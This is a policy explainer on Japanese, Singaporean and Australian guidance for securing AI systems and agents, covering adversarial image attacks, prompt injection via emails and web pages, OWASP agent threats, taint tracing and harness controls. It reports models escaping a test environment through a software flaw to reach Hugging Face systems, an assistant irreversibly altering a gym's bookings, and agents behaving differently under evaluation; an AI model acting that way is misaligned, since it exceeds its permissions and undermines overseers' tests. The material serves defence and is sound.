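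Companies that follow the guidelines may gain some legal protection. Under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act, information counts as a trade secret only if it is useful, not publicly known and managed as a secret by its owner. MIC says that taking its recommended measures to protect an AI system can help a company show that it kept the data secret, even if an attacker later extracts the data. When the manufacturer Toshiba asked whether the measures were now necessary for that protection, MIC answered that they were not and that taking them would be only one factor.

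### Image recognition in the annex

The second part of MIC's annex covers image-recognition models known as convolutional neural networks. These find simple features such as edges, combine them into shapes and then identify whole objects. MIC includes them because many newer language models also accept images, and some attacks on convolutional networks work on those language models too. It cautions that the defences may not transfer as well as the attacks.

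The annex gives the most detail on evasion attacks. In its example, small changes to a picture of a "closed to vehicles" road sign cause a model to classify it as a speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour. The developer can add altered pictures with the correct labels to the training data so that the model learns to classify them.

The provider can also check for tampering while the system is running. It makes a copy of each picture with fewer possible colours, which can remove small malicious changes, and runs the model on both versions. If the model identifies a speed limit in the original but a closed road in the copy, the picture is suspicious. The check may fail if the attacker designs changes that remain after the colours are reduced.

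An attacker can also overload an image model with a picture that takes unusually long to process. MIC suggests measuring how long ordinary pictures take and rejecting any picture that exceeds a threshold. Designers should plan for the slowest case as well as the average.

The remaining attacks in this part are poisoning, tampered models, extraction, membership inference and model inversion, which reconstructs training pictures from a model's output. Rounding the model's confidence scores can help against the last three. Developers can also make membership inference harder by keeping the model from fitting its training pictures too closely. A model that fits them too closely tends to be more confident about those pictures, which reveals that they were in the training data.

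PwC asked why membership inference and model inversion appear here but not among the threats to language models. MIC replied that the main threats to the two kinds of model may differ. That is reasonable for a text-only chatbot but less convincing for language models that accept images, since the annex mentions reports that these attacks can transfer to them. The technology company Fujitsu argued that nobody had yet shown clearly enough that the older attacks threaten generative AI.

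### What the consultation changed

MIC consulted the public on the draft from 26 December 2025 to 29 January 2026 and received 52 submissions, 14 from organisations and 38 from individuals, according to the ministry's *Results of the public comment solicitation* (2026). MIC divided them into 134 numbered comments and published its responses, in many cases stating only that it had noted the opinion.

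The Japan Association of New Economy and Rakuten asked why the draft singled out prompt injection and denial of service when Japan AISI's catalogue covers many more attacks. Fujitsu and the security company LAC also wanted a clearer basis for the choice. MIC replied that an attacker can carry out either attack with a prompt, which makes them relatively likely, and that their impact could be large.

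Likelihood and impact are sensible criteria, but MIC gave no figures for either, and the final guidelines give only likelihood as the reason for the choice. The selection works well enough for a public chatbot, but a company that trains models on data from many outside contributors might reasonably put poisoning first. The Japan Association of New Economy and Rakuten wanted MIC to call checks on training data "indispensable", but the ministry kept its statement that such checks may be important depending on the system.

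NACS asked MIC to require minimum measures from all developers and providers and to consider making them a legal duty. It also wanted advanced measures to be compulsory for important services such as government, medicine and finance. It argued that consumers cannot see how an AI system works or judge whether a company has protected it, but suffer when the protection fails. MIC said it would take the request into account in future policy but did not add any minimum measures.

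AWS Japan raised the opposite concern, arguing that the draft put too much responsibility on developers and providers, who cannot predict every use of a general-purpose model. It proposed guidance on sharing responsibility with users. MIC answered that the guidelines do not assign responsibility for threats, which leaves both requests open. A customer harmed by a manipulated chatbot can learn little from the guidelines about whether the developer, the provider or anyone else should have prevented the harm.

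Several companies wanted MIC to cover agents and the protocols that connect them to other systems. The Japan Association of New Economy asked for early advice on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to data and tools. Fujitsu wanted at least brief precautions on MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Cisco considered it contradictory for the draft to describe agents as a source of new threats and then exclude them. It argued that the diagram of an orchestrator already contained the main parts of an agent.

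MIC repeated that it could not yet identify a stable enough set of threats and measures, and said it would watch developments and respond as necessary. It also told Fujitsu that an orchestrator follows a predefined plan and an agent does not. In practice, a system that lets the model choose among twenty tools may fall between the two. Its provider could still use much of MIC's advice, because limits on permissions work the same way however the tool is chosen. Five weeks later, ASD published a joint guide with American and other partners, which shows that some agencies thought the subject was settled enough for advice.

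Most comments on data poisoning came from individuals who opposed the use of creative work without permission. Some artists use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade to add faint changes to their pictures that interfere with AI training, and they feared that MIC would treat them as attackers. The ministry replied that it was describing attacks in general, not judging whether any particular act was one, and that the guidelines create no penalties.

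An altered picture can affect a model whether or not the artist meant to attack it. One individual suggested that developers negotiate with owners to obtain unaltered data. This would also help against actual poisoning attacks, since the developer would know who supplied each file, but it would be hard for billions of pictures from the web. MIC did not add the suggestion and pointed instead to its existing note on checking the reliability of training data.

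MIC made only small changes to the draft. It added notes on configuration errors, the poisoning of document stores and the use of red teaming to check whether measures work. After a comment from PwC, it also named outside connections and the type of user as factors in how likely an attack is. It kept the two priority threats, the exclusion of agents and the voluntary status of the measures.

### Work after March 2026

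MIC has said it will respond to new threats and may add to the guidelines. The December report envisaged that the subcommittee would review such additions where necessary.

Other Japanese bodies have continued related work. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), from Japan AISI, presents a system for extending ordinary cybersecurity incident response to AI. This could help the electricity company after an attack, whereas most of MIC's measures are meant to prevent one or limit its damage.

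In July 2026 the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) released *生成AIおよびAIエージェントを安全に活用するための手引書* (2026), a handbook on the safe use of generative AI and AI agents. Participants in a training programme at IPA's Industrial Cyber Security Center produced the handbook. It is separate from MIC's guidelines and does not revise them.

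## Singapore's addendum on AI agents, October 2025 to November 2026

CSA had already drafted advice on AI agents when MIC left them out of its guidelines in March 2026. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, announced the draft of *Securing Agentic AI* on 22 October 2025, according to CSA's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025). CSA took comments until 31 December and released version 1.0 on 17 June 2026. The document is an addendum to the 2024 Guidelines and Companion Guide, and CSA wants system owners to read all three together.

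### Why CSA added to the 2024 documents

CSA explains that AI agents introduce new risks because they make plans and act on them independently. An attack can also do more damage when the system has access to tools and data.

Suppose the electricity company upgrades its customer assistant so that it can issue refunds and change payment plans. An instruction hidden in a help article, which could previously make the assistant give a wrong answer, could now make it pay a stranger. A filter that checks the assistant's answers would not stop the payment, because the assistant issues the refund as a command to the billing system.

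In a discussion paper with the research organisation FAR.AI, CSA describes conventional controls as necessary but not sufficient for agents. For example, a billing system can use a password to check that a request comes from the company's agent, but a manipulated agent still has a valid password. The paper also identifies open problems that need more investment, so owners should not expect the addendum to be a complete solution.

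### Components and levels of autonomy

An agent combines a language model with instructions, tools and often a memory that persists between tasks. An attacker can exploit each component in a different way. A false statement in a customer's message might make one answer wrong, but it could affect every later conversation if it enters the agent's memory.

The addendum grades autonomy from 0 to 3. The chip maker NVIDIA published a scale with the same numbering in 2025, and its definitions show how the levels differ. At level 0, the system calls the model once per request and returns an answer. At level 1, the system makes several calls in an order its developers have fixed. At level 2, the model makes choices at set points, such as whether to look up a tariff before answering. At level 3, the system decides which tools to use, in what order, and when to change its plan.

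Higher levels are harder to analyse because the system can behave in more ways. A level 1 system always follows the same path. A level 2 system with three yes-or-no choices has eight paths. A level 3 agent that has five tools and takes six steps can use them in 15,625 sequences, which is too many to review one by one.

Autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk, because a level 3 agent that can only read public tariffs may do less harm than a level 1 system that sends payments.

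### From a capability to a control

CSA therefore also asks what an agent can do. *Request for Comment Response* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike's response to the draft, describes three groups of capabilities. Cognitive capabilities include planning and delegating work to other agents. Interaction capabilities let the agent deal with people, websites and other systems, and operational capabilities let it run code or manage files and computers.

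Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds digital services for the public sector, uses the same three groups in its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. GovTech traces risks to an agent's components, design and capabilities, then links each risk to technical controls. This makes the framework useful for comparing very different agents. For example, the owners of a travel assistant and a purchasing assistant face some of the same risks if both can make payments.

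For the electricity company, the reasoning might run as follows:

| Capability | Group | Risk | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Cognitive | A customer's message changes the agent's goal from answering a complaint to granting a refund | Fix the order of steps for refunds |
| Internet access | Interaction | A web page contains an instruction to disclose account details | Give the agent that browses no access to customer accounts |
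| Business transactions | Interaction | The agent refunds the wrong person | Allow refunds only to the account that made the original payment |
| System management | Operational | The agent switches off logging while trying to fix an error | Remove the permission to change logging |

The controls in the table do not depend on recognising a malicious prompt. The company can also use them to identify capabilities it could do without. If customers rarely need information from other websites, removing internet access is simpler than monitoring it.

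### OWASP's fifteen threats

To identify what could go wrong, CSA draws on OWASP's list of threats to AI agents, which MIC's subcommittee had also studied. The list has fifteen entries:

| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false information in an agent's memory |
| T2 Tool misuse | An attacker gets an agent to use a permitted tool harmfully |
| T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker gains access through an agent's permissions |
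| T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or quotas |
| T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | False information spreads through memory, tools or other agents |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker changes an agent's goal or plan |
| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | An agent takes harmful or deceptive steps to complete a task |
| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Poor records prevent staff from establishing what an agent did |
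| T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as a user or an agent |
| T10 Overwhelming human in the loop | So many requests reach human reviewers that they stop checking properly |
| T11 Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks | An attacker gets an agent to run malicious code |
| T12 Agent communication poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents |
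| T13 Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A compromised or malfunctioning agent acts outside normal monitoring |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the trust between agents |
| T15 Human manipulation | An attacker uses an agent to mislead people who trust it |

These threats overlap. If a hidden instruction makes the electricity company's agent issue a refund, the instruction has changed the agent's goal (T6) and the agent has misused a tool (T2). If the agent saves the instruction for later, it has also poisoned its own memory (T1). The list is more useful for prompting discussion in a threat-modelling meeting than for counting or classifying incidents.

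Some of the threats can also arise without an attacker. For example, an agent told to clear all errors might delete its error logs. CSA's 2024 Guidelines leave AI safety out of their scope, but safety and security are hard to separate for agents, since limiting an agent's permissions protects against both manipulation and mistakes.

### How taint tracing works

Taint tracing is a way of finding out where untrusted data could influence an important action. Programmers have long used it to check ordinary software, for instance to see whether text from a web form can reach a database command. With an agent, it could work like this:

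1. The team draws the workflow, including every source of data, model call, memory store and tool.
2. It marks the sources that an outsider could influence. Customer emails and web pages are tainted. A tariff table that only two employees can edit may count as trusted.
3. It follows the tainted data through the workflow. If a model reads a tainted email, its summary is tainted too, and so is any memory that stores the summary.
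4. It marks the critical actions, such as paying a refund or deleting a record.
5. It looks for paths from tainted data to critical actions and adds a control to each one.
6. It repeats the exercise when someone adds a tool or changes the workflow.

The third step is the most likely to surprise people used to ordinary programs. A program can check that an input is a valid date and then treat it as safe. Summarising an email with a language model does not make its content safe in the same way, because the model may follow the attacker's instruction or repeat it in the summary.

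If a customer's email reaches the refund tool through a summary, the electricity company could have a person approve the refund or have an ordinary program calculate the amount from billing records. It could also split the work between two agents, so that the one that reads emails cannot issue refunds. The split helps only if the first agent sends the second restricted data, such as an account number and one of six complaint codes, instead of free text.

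The method becomes less informative as autonomy rises. If a level 3 agent can read a web page at any time and then call any tool, the team has to assume that everything after the first web page is tainted. The trace still shows that the team cannot rely on the order of events and needs controls on the tools themselves.

### A client onboarding system

CSA's practical examples include automated client onboarding, fraud detection and coding assistants. The following example uses a hypothetical bank and hypothetical figures to show how an owner could apply the method to a client onboarding system.

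The bank wants to open accounts for people who apply online. One agent reads the applicant's identity document and proof of address. An ordinary program compares the applicant's name with a sanctions list, and a second agent searches the news for reports of fraud. A third agent weighs the results and recommends whether to accept the applicant. The developers fixed the order of these steps, but the second agent chooses its own searches, so the system has some features of level 2.

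The applicant supplies the documents, and anyone can publish a web page, so both sources are tainted. The critical action is opening an account, which a criminal could use to move stolen money.

| Step | What an attacker could try | Control the bank chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | Hide the words "all checks passed" in a file | Give this agent no tools and accept only short fields, such as a name and date of birth |
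| Check the sanctions list | Change the spelling of a name | Look for near matches and refer them to an officer |
| Search the news | Publish a page that tells AI systems to ignore bad reports | Keep customer records out of this agent's reach and require links to its sources |
| Recommend a decision | Influence the recommendation through the earlier results | Let the agent recommend but not open accounts |
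| Open the account | Get a false applicant accepted | Have a program confirm that the required checks took place, then ask an officer to approve |

Without these controls, the hidden words could pass from the first agent's summary to the third agent, which might treat them as another agent's finding. The fixed fields prevent most of this, but an address field can still hold a short instruction, so the bank also limits that field's length and permitted characters.

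The program sends the sanctions result straight to the final check, so no model can rewrite it. The decision not to use an agent here is probably the most valuable choice in the design.

Human approval is harder to get right. If the bank receives 300 applications a day and an officer needs four minutes for each, the work takes 20 hours, which is full-time work for about three officers. If applications double and staffing does not, officers have only two minutes for each and are less likely to notice a forged document. The bank could instead send officers only the doubtful cases and place low transfer limits on accounts that the system opens automatically.

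The second design would still let through a convincing forgery if there were no bad news attached to the name, and the transfer limit would reduce the loss but not prevent it. The bank would have to estimate how often this might happen, test the system with forged applications and decide whether the remaining loss was acceptable.

### Controls by stage and role

In the draft, the first digit of a control's number shows its lifecycle stage, as in the 2024 documents, but the rest of the numbering does not always match. Guideline 4.3 in 2024 covers updates and continuous learning, while control 4.3 in the draft addendum covers monitoring and logging. A company that uses both can avoid confusion by citing the document as well as the number.

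During planning, the owner maps the workflow and assesses the risks. Senior managers take part because choosing between an agent that recommends refunds and one that pays them is a business decision. Developers can then show the managers how much extra protection an agent that pays refunds would need.

Two of the draft's development controls are supply chain security (2.1) and limiting agency (2.7). An agent's supply chain includes both the model and the tools it connects to. Purchasing staff can ask who maintains a tool, and developers can remove functions that the task does not require. For example, an agent that only looks for a free afternoon needs a calendar tool that can read appointments, but it does not need to create or delete them.

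Control 3.3 covers security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at deployment. Developers have to decide which MCP servers an agent may contact and what each server may do. A malicious server could return a hidden instruction along with the data the agent requested.

Control 4.3 sets out the cybersecurity team's main task once the agent is running. As CrowdStrike describes the draft, the agent's calls should pass through a central gateway, which records them for the team that monitors the organisation's other systems. The team can withdraw the agent's access if something looks wrong. If the electricity company's agent normally issues ten refunds a day but issues forty in an hour, the gateway could stop the next one while someone investigates.

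The gateway then becomes a target itself. Anyone who can change its rules may be able to give every agent new permissions. CrowdStrike recommended that owners include such systems in their threat models and control changes to the rules.

When a company retires an agent, its staff should also cancel the agent's passwords and connections. The 2024 guideline on disposal advises deleting the model, but that alone would leave the passwords and connections active.

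### When the vendor runs the agent

Many companies will rent an agent instead of building one. The vendor then controls the model, the workflow and often the logs, so the buyer may be unable to trace tainted data inside the system. CSA acknowledges this problem for some hosted services in its draft. According to CrowdStrike's summary, the draft suggests that buyers use the framework to ask vendors better questions, carry out red teaming, and escalate residual risks for formal acceptance.

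The electricity company could ask the vendor specific questions, such as what outside content the agent reads and which tools it can use afterwards. It could also ask whether the vendor logs every tool call, who can see those logs and how quickly the vendor can disconnect the agent. The company could not tell from an answer such as "we use advanced guardrails" whether an email can trigger a refund.

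Testers can check some of the answers by red teaming. With the vendor's permission, they could, for example, send an email containing a hidden refund request to a test account and see whether the agent acts on it.

The buyer still controls its own side of the connection. The electricity company can set its billing system to reject any refund from the agent above S$50 and to accept no more than 20 a day. Whatever happens inside the vendor's system, the agent then cannot pay out more than S$1,000 a day through that connection. This limit is more useful than a promise about the model because the company can test and enforce it without the vendor's help.

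Some risk will remain for the buyer to accept formally. The person who accepts it should know if the vendor has refused to explain how its agent handles untrusted content.

### What two respondents wanted changed

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore represents nearly 650 companies, many of them potential buyers or sellers of AI agents. Its members have an interest in keeping compliance cheap and consistent across countries. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the chamber welcomed CSA's confirmation that the addendum was not mandatory.

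The chamber liked the idea of taint tracing but asked how companies could do it without buying new, resource-intensive systems. It also asked for help in defining trust and criticality, which vary between industries. That request is fair, because two competent teams could mark the same supplier's database differently, and the one that called it trusted would find fewer dangerous paths. The chamber suggested drawing on existing data protection guidelines, for example by recommending that companies classify their data. That could help, but a label such as "confidential" shows who may read a file and doesn't show whether an attacker wrote part of it.

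AmChamSG also asked CSA what "adequate" human oversight meant, especially for irreversible decisions and for agents that act faster than people can follow. It proposed examples of further safeguards, such as regular penetration tests after changes to an application. On personal data, it preferred aligning with existing certifications over adding new requirements for agents. It also wanted a reference to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

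CrowdStrike sells a cloud platform that protects computers, identities and data. It suggested that CSA recognise "unified data layers" as a foundation for securing agents and encourage owners to consider platform approaches. It also wanted the addendum to mention AI detection and response, a new category of security product, and to present security teams that use AI agents as a model for others. These changes would help sell products like CrowdStrike's, although the company asked CSA to keep its core guidance product-neutral.

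Some of its other requests would help owners regardless of what they buy. It asked for examples of what to record in an agent's logs, including the agent's level of autonomy, which tool it used and who approved the action. It also asked for a short checklist of what to expect from vendors of hosted agents, with examples of which controls the vendor is responsible for and which the customer is. Finally, it proposed a baseline set of controls and an enhanced set for agents with more autonomy or impact. Small companies would benefit most from the baseline, because they may not have the staff to choose from a long catalogue of controls.

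The final version keeps the main method that both respondents had praised. On the release page, CSA still describes workflow mapping, an assessment based on capabilities, controls across the lifecycle and examples at different levels of autonomy. It thanks contributors from industry, government and other countries but does not list what it changed in response, so the chamber's members would have to compare the two versions to find out. MIC, by contrast, published its responses to the comments on its draft.

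### Advice to individuals on personal agents

The addendum is written for organisations with developers, managers and a security team, but individuals were also starting to use agents themselves. On 28 May 2026, three weeks before the final addendum, CSA published an advisory on agents such as OpenClaw. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw* (2026) describes the advisory as directed at both individuals and organisations. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, CSA recommended least privilege, human approval, regular updates and trusted "skills" (add-ons that give an agent new abilities).

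In July, CSA (2026) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecommunications, issued advice to individuals on generative AI in general. The advice covers protecting personal information, checking AI-generated content and keeping healthy boundaries with AI systems (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Most of it concerns what people tell a chatbot and whether they believe its answers.

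On 6 November 2026, CSA (2026) issued an advisory with GovTech and IMDA on what an agent can do with someone's accounts. It applies to agents that can manage emails, browse websites and make bookings. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) lists OpenClaw, Muse and Grok Bot among the examples. The agencies warn that people who use agents "cannot treat them like human assistants" by giving them the same broad access and trust, as CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026) reports.

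The agencies advise people to connect only the apps an agent needs, restrict its access to sensitive accounts and specify that it must ask before deleting or sharing files (Lee, 2026, *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*). Someone who wants help with restaurant bookings could connect a calendar but not an email account. Email is especially risky because other services send password-reset links there, and an attacker who controls the agent might use the links to take over a shopping or bank account.

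This guidance repeats least privilege and human approval but omits the workflow map and the taint trace. Few users could produce either for a commercial product, and they cannot put a gateway in front of it, so they depend on the vendor's settings. Giving an agent read-only access protects files more reliably than telling it in a chat to ask before deleting them, because the storage service will refuse the deletion, whereas a malicious web page may cause the agent to ignore the instruction.

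Individuals also have nobody to escalate a residual risk to. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026), the agencies say users remain responsible for how they use these agents and may be liable for what the agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law. A company can negotiate a contract with its vendor before accepting that responsibility, but a person who installs an agent on a phone usually gets standard terms. The safest choice for that person may be not to connect a bank account to the agent.

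## Australia's advice on agents and frontier models, 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the Five Eyes countries, including CISA and NSA, issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, while CSA was still revising its addendum. The guide is for organisations that design, build, sell or run AI agents. The agencies advise managing agents within existing security frameworks, because an agent is still software running on a network.

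In the same year, ASD and the Department of Home Affairs published advice on "frontier" models, the most capable AI models available. Companies that adopt agents have to protect them from manipulation and mistakes, but this advice deals mainly with attackers who use AI, whom a company may face even if it uses no AI itself.

### Five groups of risk

Privilege risks come from the access an agent has. In the agencies' example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments through the agent. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. In the logs, the trusted agent appears to be doing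 its job, which delays detection.

Design and configuration risks come from poor choices made before the agent starts work. In the agencies' scenario, a customer-support agent gets permission when it starts up to use account tools, and keeps relying on that permission. An attacker who has compromised the agent's scheduling component uses the old permission to reach those tools. Because the company has not separated its agents, the attacker can then reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

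Behaviour risks can arise without any attacker. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts. ASD (2026) cites an August ABC News report that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The agencies warn that some agents behave differently during evaluation, so a good test result is weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software.

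Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. A small coordination fault can make agents plan the same task repeatedly until the system runs short of computing power. If one agent then invents a result, the next may accept it as true. Attackers can also publish malicious tools under familiar names, with persuasive descriptions that make agents more likely to choose them.

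Accountability risks arise when it is hard to establish who or what caused an action. If separate agents plan a payment, fetch the records and send the money, staff may be unable to tell which one made a mistake. They may also be unable to reproduce the mistake, since the same prompt can lead to different actions.

The agencies arrange their recommendations by stage, from design to operation, rather than by risk. The table pairs each group of risks with the controls that seem most relevant to it.

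| Risk group | Controls | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Minimum access; a separate cryptographic identity for each agent; short-lived credentials for high-impact actions | The agent misuses access that its task really requires |
| Design and configuration | A fresh permission check for every request; isolated zones for different agents; an approved list of tools and versions | An attacker compromises a tool after its approval |
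| Behaviour | Explicit prohibitions; tests under varied conditions; human approval for high-impact actions; a way to return to an earlier version | The agent does harm through an action that nobody classed as high-impact |
| Structure | Limits on resource use; checks on what tools return; separate agents for reading, coordinating and acting | False information arrives in a valid format |
| Accountability | A single log of exchanges between agents, which the agents cannot alter; records of sources; named people responsible for errors | The log grows too large for anyone to review properly |

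The four stages contain more than 100 recommendations, and the agencies do not rank them. A small company could reasonably start with permissions, because the agencies consider least privilege critical and say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring approval from several AI agents. This needs care, because agents that use the same model and read the same malicious document may all make the same mistake. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. For a payment, an ordinary program that compares it with the invoice would provide a more independent check.

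### How much autonomy to allow

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks that have little value. CSA's method, by contrast, starts with an agent's capabilities and matches controls to them.

The restriction to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with some of the agencies' other advice. They recommend human approval, as well as agreement between agents, for high-stakes actions, but an organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would rarely need this. They also acknowledge that agents already support critical work in defence and infrastructure.

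ASD (2026) announced the guide with advice to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. That limit makes more sense as a starting point, since the agencies also recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in phases and withdrawing it after failures. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise containment and the ability to reverse actions over efficiency.

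On 24 July, ASD (2026) again advised organisations to increase autonomy only as their confidence and means of assurance mature. It was responding to a test at OpenAI that went wrong. OpenAI had given a group of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, a benchmark of hacking skill with the usual safeguards switched off. To obtain the solution, the models got out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, and then accessed the systems of the model repository Hugging Face.

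The agencies do not define "low-risk", but advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the electricity company, looking up a tariff would clearly qualify as low-risk. Crediting a small amount to a customer's bill might also qualify, because staff can reverse it. Disconnecting a household would not, since someone there might depend on medical equipment.

The gym case shows why the company should classify actions as well as tasks. Booking a class is a harmless task, yet another customer lost a place on the waiting list because of what the assistant did. Allowing the assistant to change only its own user's bookings would have prevented this, provided the booking system enforced the limit.

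The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In their example, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the necessary access, so it deletes the evidence of an attack along with the unneeded entries. The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, must decide which actions need human approval.

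Australia's separate guidance for government bodies that use agents recommends central oversight arrangements known as "control towers", according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

### Security in the agent harness

An agent's harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. ASD (2026) described the harness as an engineered system that handles planning, tool use, output checking and coordination between agents. ASD's main point was that a good harness can matter as much as the model when an organisation uses AI to find software flaws. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026) dates this update to 13 July 2026.

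In September, ASD released guidance on how an agent's harness affects security, governance and operational risk. ASD holds that prompt injection cannot be fixed and that organisations should put controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. That month, ASD also added controls on agents' tools and permissions to the *Information security manual*.

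The UK National Cyber Security Centre, which co-wrote the May guide, had already warned that language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data" (quoted in TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*). By contrast, an ordinary database program can send a command and a customer's name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

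The British centre's David C argued that detecting malicious prompts and training models to favour genuine instructions would not solve the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he advised reducing the likelihood and impact of an injection instead, and reconsidering the use of a language model if the remaining risk is too high. The May guide still recommends filters and a clear ranking of instructions, but states that such input controls only partially mitigate the risks.

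Suppose the electricity company's agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to send a refund to a stranger's account. The model follows the instruction and writes a request to the refund tool. This request is only text until the harness carries it out. A program in the harness first compares the account number with the one in the logged-in customer's record, finds that they differ and blocks the refund. The wording of the email does not affect this check, because the program only compares two numbers.

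Company staff can also test such a check directly by sending the tool a thousand requests with wrong account numbers and confirming that it rejects them all. They cannot test every sentence that might mislead the model. The check keeps working when the supplier replaces the model, whereas the company would have to test the new model's resistance to injection again.

This approach would not catch a hidden instruction that tells the agent to give the logged-in customer an undeserved refund, because the account numbers would match. The company would also need to check the refund against its billing records or have a person approve the payment. A filter that uses another language model has the same basic weakness as the agent. The harness is software, so it can also contain ordinary flaws, like the one the models exploited in OpenAI's test.

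The buyer of an agent may not control its harness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides responsibility for securing agents among model developers, the organisations that deploy them, and the providers of tools and harnesses. If the electricity company rents a finished agent, it should find out which of these firms checks each action.

### Attackers with stronger models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced software and cyber security skills, on 7 April 2026. Two days later, ASD (2026) warned that such models were steadily reducing the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws. ASD stressed that these models find existing flaws rather than create new ones. The warning therefore applies to any organisation with vulnerable software, even if it doesn't use AI.

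In a second paper on 30 April, ASD (2026) reviewed evidence that included tests of Claude Mythos by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute found that the model was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual hacking tasks, but was the first to link them into a complete intrusion on its own. On some runs it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The simulations had no active defenders or security alerts, and the model often failed to progress where the testers had separated parts of the network, particularly office systems from industrial equipment. ASD concluded that well-implemented defences still slow attackers who use AI.

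Other evidence in the paper was less reassuring. Claude Mythos kept improving as the institute gave it more computing power, and was still improving when the tests ended. Researchers had also used cheap models that anyone can download to reproduce many of its techniques for finding flaws. ASD therefore considers it unsafe to assume that attackers will lag many months behind the best models.

In June the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint statement on how they expect attack and defence to change. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive.

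### Faster patching and a smaller attack surface

In April, ASD mainly advised organisations to give attackers fewer systems to reach and less time to exploit each flaw. It recommended disconnecting systems that do not need outside access, restricting the remaining connections and replacing software that vendors no longer support. It also recommended a "patch every day" mentality, above all for systems exposed to the internet.

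ASD suggests considering every patch, whatever its severity rating, because attackers can combine minor flaws. For example, one flaw might reveal employees' usernames, another might allow unlimited password guesses, and a third might let any employee's account open an administrator's page. Each could receive a low rating, but together they could give an outsider control of the system. Ratings may also arrive too late if AI finds flaws faster than specialists can assess them.

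Fast patching is risky because an untested update can break a working system. ASD advises organisations to reconsider how long they test patches and to consider more frequent maintenance periods. The electricity company might update its public website the same night but test a billing-system patch on a copy for a few hours first. ASD also suggests using reputable cloud software, because the provider patches it.

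Home Affairs gave federal agencies similar instructions in policy advisory 001-2026, which KBI.Media's *Securing Identities, Privileges, And Access Paths Will Enable AI To Operate* (2026) dates to 26 May. In the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), the department warns of a "vulnerability storm" and calls consistent use of the fundamentals the government's most effective defence. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* says agencies should prioritise the existing security framework, ASD's manual and the Essential Eight. They should also confirm which executives are accountable and close any serious gaps that attackers using AI could exploit.

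iTnews describes the advisory as mandatory. The department, in the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF*, defines advisories as guidance that helps agencies implement the framework. The difference may matter little for the basic measures, because the framework already requires agencies to adopt many of them.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) set out immediate, short-term, medium-term and long-term actions for government, critical infrastructure and large companies. On 5 August ASD (2026) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) used a similar sequence in guidance for boards. They put secure configuration and fixing software flaws first, followed by old systems, stronger identity checks, incident plans and tighter limits on access, including access by AI agents. Using AI for defence is a medium-term priority.

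The guidance gives directors questions to put to management, such as whether the company could still detect and respond to an attack that took hours instead of days, or keep its most important services running after losing a critical system. It also advises directors to consider who owns or influences their AI suppliers. AICD (2026) accepts that smaller companies and non-profits may not be able to follow every step.

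The board guidance is less strict about patching than ASD's April advice. The board guidance calls for deadlines based on risk, or automatic updates where they would cause little disruption. A company could meet that standard and still leave a low-rated flaw open for weeks. Directors can guard against this by asking another of the suggested questions, whether the company is delaying repairs because it considers a weakness minor.

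### Whether agencies need the strongest models

Home Affairs says in its advisory that federal agencies do not need the most advanced frontier models to stay protected. New Zealand's NCSC makes the same claim in almost identical words in *Cyber readiness in the frontier AI era*, so the agreement probably reflects a shared policy more than a separate finding. iTnews points out that the Australian position does not ban advanced AI for defence.

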